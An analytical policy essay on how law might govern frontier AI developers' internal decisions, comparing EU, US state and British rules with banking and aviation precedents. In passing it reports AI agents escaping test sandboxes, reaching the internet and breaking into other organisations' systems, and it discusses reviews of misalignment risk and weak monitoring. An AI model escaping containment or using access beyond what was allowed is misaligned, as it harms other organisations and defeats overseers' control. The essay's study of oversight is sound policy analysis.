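Anthropic has written its own bill, which it was circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Requiring the government to go to court would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government would have to prove an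 imminent catastrophic risk using evidence held mostly by the company. In the EU, the Commission can order urgent measures without going to court.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to be reintroduced. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expected a national law in early 2027, which seems optimistic.

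### Should federal law override the states?

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After criticism, the company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A broad override clause could remove the duty to publish a framework and follow it, and a federal law might not replace that duty with anything as strong.

President Donald Trump has been trying to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the order, he complained of "50 discordant State ones". The law firm Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department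 might challenge the RAISE Act. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

The complaint that laws are inconsistent is fairly weak here. Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten to match California's law, and three states now use the same definition of an incident. OpenAI has called this process "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard, though Calvin replied that it sounded like "normal federalism".

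A better argument for federal law is that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting, acknowledge this. They therefore find it odd that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal models. SB 53 expressly lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but doesn't expressly let it share the quarterly summaries on internal use. New York's office may share both.

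Both states can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Congress could therefore create a single reporting system without abolishing the rest of the state laws.

### Britain: testing by agreement

Britain's approach dates from a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Leading developers agreed there that governments should be able to test their most capable models before release, and the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute to carry out the tests. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set themselves.

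The Seoul commitments also cover internal governance. Companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and the EU's Code later developed this promise into a much more detailed scheme. But nobody can enforce the Seoul commitments. OpenAI had signed them two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Britain had no power to penalize a company for failing to meet them.

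The institute's strength is its expertise. It and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, and Arnold and Llerena recommend the institute as a source of trusted advice for American policymakers. Companies may find it easier to share an unfinished model with an organisation that cannot fine them. But the institute depends on their goodwill, because it has no legal power to demand a model, see internal emails or delay a release.

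Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). On 30 November, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial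 use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

There is a reasonable case for this order, since most frontier AI developers are American and a British law alone would put less pressure on them than the threat of losing the whole EU market. International rules would also make it harder for companies to move risky work to the most lenient country. But the G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so any text it agrees on is likely to be general. Waiting for that text could delay a British bill until 2028. Britain also has more leverage than this argument implies, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Google has admitted to break-ins of its own.

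The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026, is a voluntary international agreement. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted more specific commitments when they signed the EU's Code, so the Call adds little to their obligations.

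The table compares the four sets of rules as they stood in December 2026.

| | EU | California | New York | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | The AI Act is; the Code is not | Yes | From January 2027 | No |
| Duty on internal governance | Detailed, but only in the Code | Publish governance practices and follow them | The same, described in detail | Voluntary promise to assign roles and resources |
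| Reach over unreleased models | Disputed | Covers internal use, but few incidents are reportable | The same, for models with a link to New York | Testing if the company agrees |
| Strongest sanction | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | None |

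## Can legal rules repair a failing board?

The EU, California and New York have all written rules about how frontier AI developers govern themselves, and the rules are too new for anyone to know whether they work. The case for them rests on five claims:

1. The failures came from decisions that a rule can assign to named people.
2. Duties of this kind change how people behave.
3. Someone outside the company can check compliance while there is still time to act.
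4. The sanctions cost more than the company gains by going ahead anyway.
5. Competition between companies does not cancel the effect.

A legal duty achieves almost nothing if any of these claims is completely false, but it may still help with some failures or some companies if a claim is only partly true.

### Did anyone own the decisions that went wrong?

Several of OpenAI's failures in the summer of 2026 involved decisions that a rule could have assigned to one named person, who would have had to write down the reasons. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop. Management chose which tests the automated monitors would cover, and somebody let testing resume on 7 July. At Anthropic, a rule could have required a named person to confirm that an outside firm's test environments were offline before any test began.

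Other failures happened before anyone knew there was a decision to make. Engineers at OpenAI saw strange traffic in May but reportedly did not understand it. A rule could require staff to pass on anything they cannot explain, but they would still have to find it strange enough to mention.

The claim fits the events of November 2023 least well. Named people, OpenAI's directors, already had the power to dismiss Sam Altman, and they used it.

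Naming people also carries a risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A test manager who fears personal blame might likewise avoid the tests most likely to reveal a danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the process behind a decision, such as whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than its outcome. That is sensible, but a regulator investigating a disaster will find it hard to ignore the outcome.

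### What similar duties did in finance

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's accounts. Section 404 also requires managers to assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion on those controls.

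The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct published accounts. Of the 56 companies exempt from the auditor's check, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the other 44 (59%). This gap is weak evidence that the check improves controls. The sample does not represent companies in general, and a gap of that size among 100 companies could easily arise by chance. The exempt companies are also smaller and might have had worse controls anyway. Since every company in the sample had published wrong accounts, the figures cannot show how many errors the check prevents.

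The economist Peter Iliev made a cleaner comparison in a 2010 paper. For several years, companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying with Section 404. Companies just above that threshold are much like those just below it, so any difference between them probably came from the rule. Iliev found that the companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but that compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

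At a House hearing in 2025, the chief executive of Arcutis, a skin-treatment company, said it had spent $11 million so far on the auditor's check. That would be a minor expense for a frontier AI developer. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told the same hearing about indirect costs that may affect companies of any size, and Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* quotes testimony about lower research spending and fewer patents. For AI developers, slower research would matter more than the direct expense, although people who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome the slowdown.

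Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, made a more fundamental criticism. His *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025) lists early warning of trouble among the Act's benefits, but he told the hearing that "compliance is not the same as accuracy". A company with excellent controls can still have wrong accounts, and one with poor controls can have correct ones. Similarly, an AI developer could have a risk committee and an independent risk executive and still release a dangerous model. Accounting failures can at least be counted, because companies must publicly correct accounts they get wrong. AI safety has no equivalent, so regulators will find it harder to learn whether their rules work.

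Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is closer in aim to Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice. Regulators approve each senior manager, and the bank must write down what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime as a move away from collective responsibility after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

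Most evidence about the effects of Britain's senior managers regime comes from people's opinions. In a survey that the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2020, about 95% of firms said the regime had a positive effect on behaviour. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) credits it with a key role in improving standards but admits that it is costly to administer. Hickman (2024) concluded that senior managers had become more responsible, but reported continuing debate about enforcement and culture. Banks answering their regulator's survey and a government assessing its own policy both have reasons to be favourable. The regime also applied to all British banks at once, so researchers have no good comparison group.

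Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had to pay £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready for a computer migration, which then locked customers out of their accounts. Abarca's lapse resembles Anthropic's failure to check an outside firm's test environments, so a rule can cover that kind of mistake, although his fine came five years after the migration.

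Companies also adapt to the wording of a rule. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, by Sakalauskaite and Harris, examines pay at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019, when a cap limited bonuses relative to fixed pay. Total pay grew no more slowly for the bankers most affected by the cap. A bank could comply by raising fixed pay. Similarly, an AI developer required to appoint a risk executive could comply by giving the title to someone with no influence.

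Rules passed after a scandal can also weaken once the scandal fades. According to Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2026 to raise the threshold for requiring the auditor's check from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion.

### Checking in time

Credit Suisse had one of the most closely supervised boards in Europe. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical. The bank still collapsed over a weekend in March 2023, and UBS took it over. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA had broad powers and used many of them, but never used the strongest.

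Credit Suisse was so large that withdrawing its licence would have caused the collapse that FINMA wanted to prevent. The European Commission could face the same difficulty if it considered recalling a model that millions of people and businesses rely on. FINMA later asked for the power to impose fines and for a senior managers regime, both of which are much easier to use than licence withdrawal.

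The problem began earlier with the Boeing 737 MAX, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing, and some Boeing employees certified parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the flight-control software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it wasn't fixed, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

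The AI Act also leaves AI companies to do most of the checking themselves. Some delegation is unavoidable while companies have most of the experts, but the AI Office has far fewer people than the FAA to review the companies' checks.

Frontier AI is also unusually hard to check quickly. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating research. The review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so the next model can already be due by the time a review is published.

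Even a fast reviewer needs specific claims to check, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and training may only have taught it to do well on the available tests. If Cotra is right, it would be premature for the law to require companies to prove that a model is safe, but not to require them to publish the evidence.

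A further problem is that discovering a risk does not make anyone act on it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests borrowing from the rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. A company would score each internal model *m* with a formula:

ECAR(*m*) = C(*m*) × A(*m*) × R(*m*)

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", is a score found by multiplying three numbers, C, A and R. C is the computation used to train the model, adjusted for how effectively the company used it. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a model with C of 10^27, A of 0.8 and R of 0.5 would score 4 × 10^26. Models with higher scores would automatically need stronger controls, such as tighter network isolation or more independent audits. Mehta also counts hours of outside testing, weighted by the testers' access.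 An hour with full access to the model's internals counts fully, while an hour with only ordinary customer access counts for a fifth.

The formula would have worked poorly for OpenAI's prototype. A model in a sealed test environment has a reach close to zero and therefore a very low score, but OpenAI's environment was not sealed. Mehta partly anticipates this problem by setting a small minimum value of R for very capable models. However, the score would still depend on what the company believed about its containment, and OpenAI's belief was wrong.

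### Sanctions and the gain from proceeding

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever its expected gain exceeded the likely penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine would be €600 million. If the developer puts the chance of that fine at one in four, the expected cost is €150 million, less than three days of sales.

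AI companies have much more money at stake in the race than in fines. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that total is committed years ahead. A company with commitments that large has more to fear from falling behind its competitors than from a fine.

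Boeing's case suggests that losing the right to sell a product matters more than a fine. The company paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million in 2021 for misleading the FAA, while the worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX cost it roughly $20 billion, about 80 times as much. But the prospect of a grounding had not made Boeing careful enough, presumably because the people involved did not expect the aircraft to crash. Sanctions mainly deter people who know they are taking a serious risk. OpenAI's on-call staff apparently thought on 27 June that the test could safely continue, and a larger fine would not have corrected that mistake.

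Penalties for individuals could deter decisions that executives make knowingly. An executive receives only part of the profit from an early release but would bear the full effect of a ban from the industry. The AI Act has no such penalty. If the report about warnings to OpenAI's executives is accurate, a senior managers regime would have been most useful for that failure, because someone would have had to show what reasonable steps they took after reading the emails.

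### Rivals and the antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. In July, senior employees of several companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A company that pauses alone may lose its lead without making the world any safer, because its rivals carry on.

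A statute can slow every company in a market at once without requiring them to trust each other, which is a good reason to prefer law to promises. But its reach ends at the border, and Amodei himself thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies feel able to slow down. The EU has more influence than its small AI industry would suggest, because companies everywhere want to sell there, but that influence helps little with models they keep for internal use.

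Competition is also a bigger obstacle to some duties than to others. Confirming that a test environment is offline might take an afternoon, and recording who decided to continue a test takes even less time. Neither gives a rival a meaningful advantage. A duty to withhold a finished model for three months is far more vulnerable to competitive pressure. Companies could have avoided most of the failures of 2026 without losing much time, so the argument that nobody can slow down alone is a poor excuse for those failures.

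Antitrust law can be an obstacle when companies try to solve the competition problem together. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for.

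In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to companies choosing "collective restraint" over "individual accountability". They accept that a company may slow its own work for safety, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The suit looks difficult to win. Competitors can legally make similar decisions separately, so the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and public support for an essay is thin evidence of one. Amodei had also acknowledged the problem in the essay and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks about who will pause and for how long, which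 a joint slowdown would require.

If the law required every company to slow down, the slowdown would not depend on a private agreement. Mehta's proposal includes a version of this, in which required safeguards tighten across the sector when capabilities advance unusually fast. Such a law seems to have little chance in Washington for now, since President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

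### What the law could have done for OpenAI's board

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. Wade and Bach (2023), two business school professors writing days later, thought the directors had acted clumsily but were right to intervene if they believed Altman was taking OpenAI too far from its mission. The professors considered AI safety the clear loser and concluded that self-regulation would not be enough and governments had to step in.

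A law that only gave boards more authority would not have changed the outcome at OpenAI, where the directors backed down because staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

The better argument is that outside rules are much harder to escape by moving to another company. If a regulator had forbidden a particular test at OpenAI, the same rule would have applied to staff who moved to Microsoft. Binding limits on all companies also give people less reason to fight over who sits on the board. But these limits don't help directors who want to change the company's leadership or strategy, and staff and investors can still pressure politicians.

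### Named owners, an outside stop and two clocks

Companies may also comply only on paper. OpenAI published a framework that assigned responsibility for risk in roughly the same week that its agents first reached the internet during training. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a long-standing idea in organisation theory that organisations adopt structures that make them look legitimate and then carry on as before. Their proposal is meant to make such superficial compliance harder to hide.

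One proposal would require every frontier AI developer to publicly answer three questions: who inside the company can stop the work, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer would count only if it included a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop the work that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything could admit that instead.

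| Measure | What the company would do | What it might have changed at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each decision | Record beforehand who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone can reverse it | A senior person would have had to justify continuing the test after the alarm of 27 June |
| An outside supervisor | Give an independent team the access of an employee and the power to halt a short list of actions | The team could have halted the tests, if it had seen the alarm and its list covered tests already under way |
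| Two published times | State how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and what must be finished before the next step | OpenAI might have had to understand the July break-in to its own systems before restarting tests |

The supervisor is the most ambitious part of the proposal. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive. Creating that power would fill a gap in Measure 8.1, which requires a risk executive but does not give that person the power to stop work.

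The proposed list of actions the supervisor could halt covers starting very large training runs, releasing very capable models and "allowing autonomous agents to operate outside a sandbox" (a sealed test environment). It would not cover OpenAI's decision to continue tests in a sandbox that its staff wrongly trusted, because OpenAI never decided to let its agents out. A contract would need to state that the supervisor may also halt a test when nobody can show that the sandbox is secure.

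The published times can serve as a warning sign, but they don't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. A company could also distort them by starting one clock late or defining the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to try this and would have the supervisor keep the raw records. The concept of "review debt" is more useful than either number. This debt builds up when a company starts its next model before resolving the serious questions about the last one. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first odd traffic and an audit that explained it.

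The proposal has three stages. First, any company could publish its answers immediately, without waiting for others. Next, a contract would give the supervisor the power to stop work. It could take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that no company had to slow down before the others. Finally, a law would bind companies that refused to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may have an interest in companies adopting the idea.

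Nobody has tried the scheme, and the independent body at its centre does not exist. Publication is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort. A regulator could ask for the same four items today, and a company's failure to name the person able to stop a test would be an important finding.

### Can companies correct themselves?

Many people in the industry would answer that companies have already begun to correct their mistakes, faster than any regulator could have forced them to. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

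OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

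These steps slowed OpenAI in a close race, so they were more than publicity. They show that a company can stop when its leaders want to. But they came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the second pause followed another escape a month after the first pause began. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the earlier release delayed its progress by weeks.

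Anthropic made the most far-reaching offer. Amodei compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and committed the company to giving them lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

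*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. The point about authority is the strongest, because METR can only publish its opinion, while a bank supervisor can order a bank to make changes.

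METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise its host. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training.

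The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report and was done before the new access began. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

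The November reviews had better access, but Anthropic limited the evidence that one of them could include. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which may well be true, but readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points where they would most like to see the evidence.

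Outside review has so far been better than the self-assessment that came before it. A company that gives critics access and publishes their criticism limits what it can plausibly claim. But METR found serious faults in Anthropic's reasoning in February and again in October, and the arrangement did not oblige the company to stop or change anything in response.

### How much of this did the law cause?

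The timing suggests that the companies had more immediate reasons to act than the law. OpenAI announced its August pause about two weeks after the EU gained the power to fine it, but six days before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. An escape prompted the September pause, and the release was shelved because of poor test results. Anthropic began searching its old records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. At that point, no European regulator could have fined either company.

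Legal pressure may still have helped. By August, 42 attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI, and it helps a company in that position to be able to show a court that it stopped. Executives can fear both an accident and a lawsuit, and the two motives can't be told apart from public records. The government was involved in Anthropic's case without a binding law. About a month before METR's team began its work, the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

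The law's influence is easiest to see in companies' documents, and it has not always been good. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays several complaints from Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode. Among them is that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which is weaker than its voluntary safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. If he is right, California's penalties for breaking a published framework may have encouraged Anthropic to write a weaker one. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting California's law when AI regulation was unpopular and adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons.

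Calvin also complained that Anthropic had dropped a voluntary limit from its safety policy. The policy once committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Amodei again cited flexibility as the reason for the change. Neither the EU's Code nor California's law would have prevented it, because both let a company rewrite its own limits as long as it explains why.
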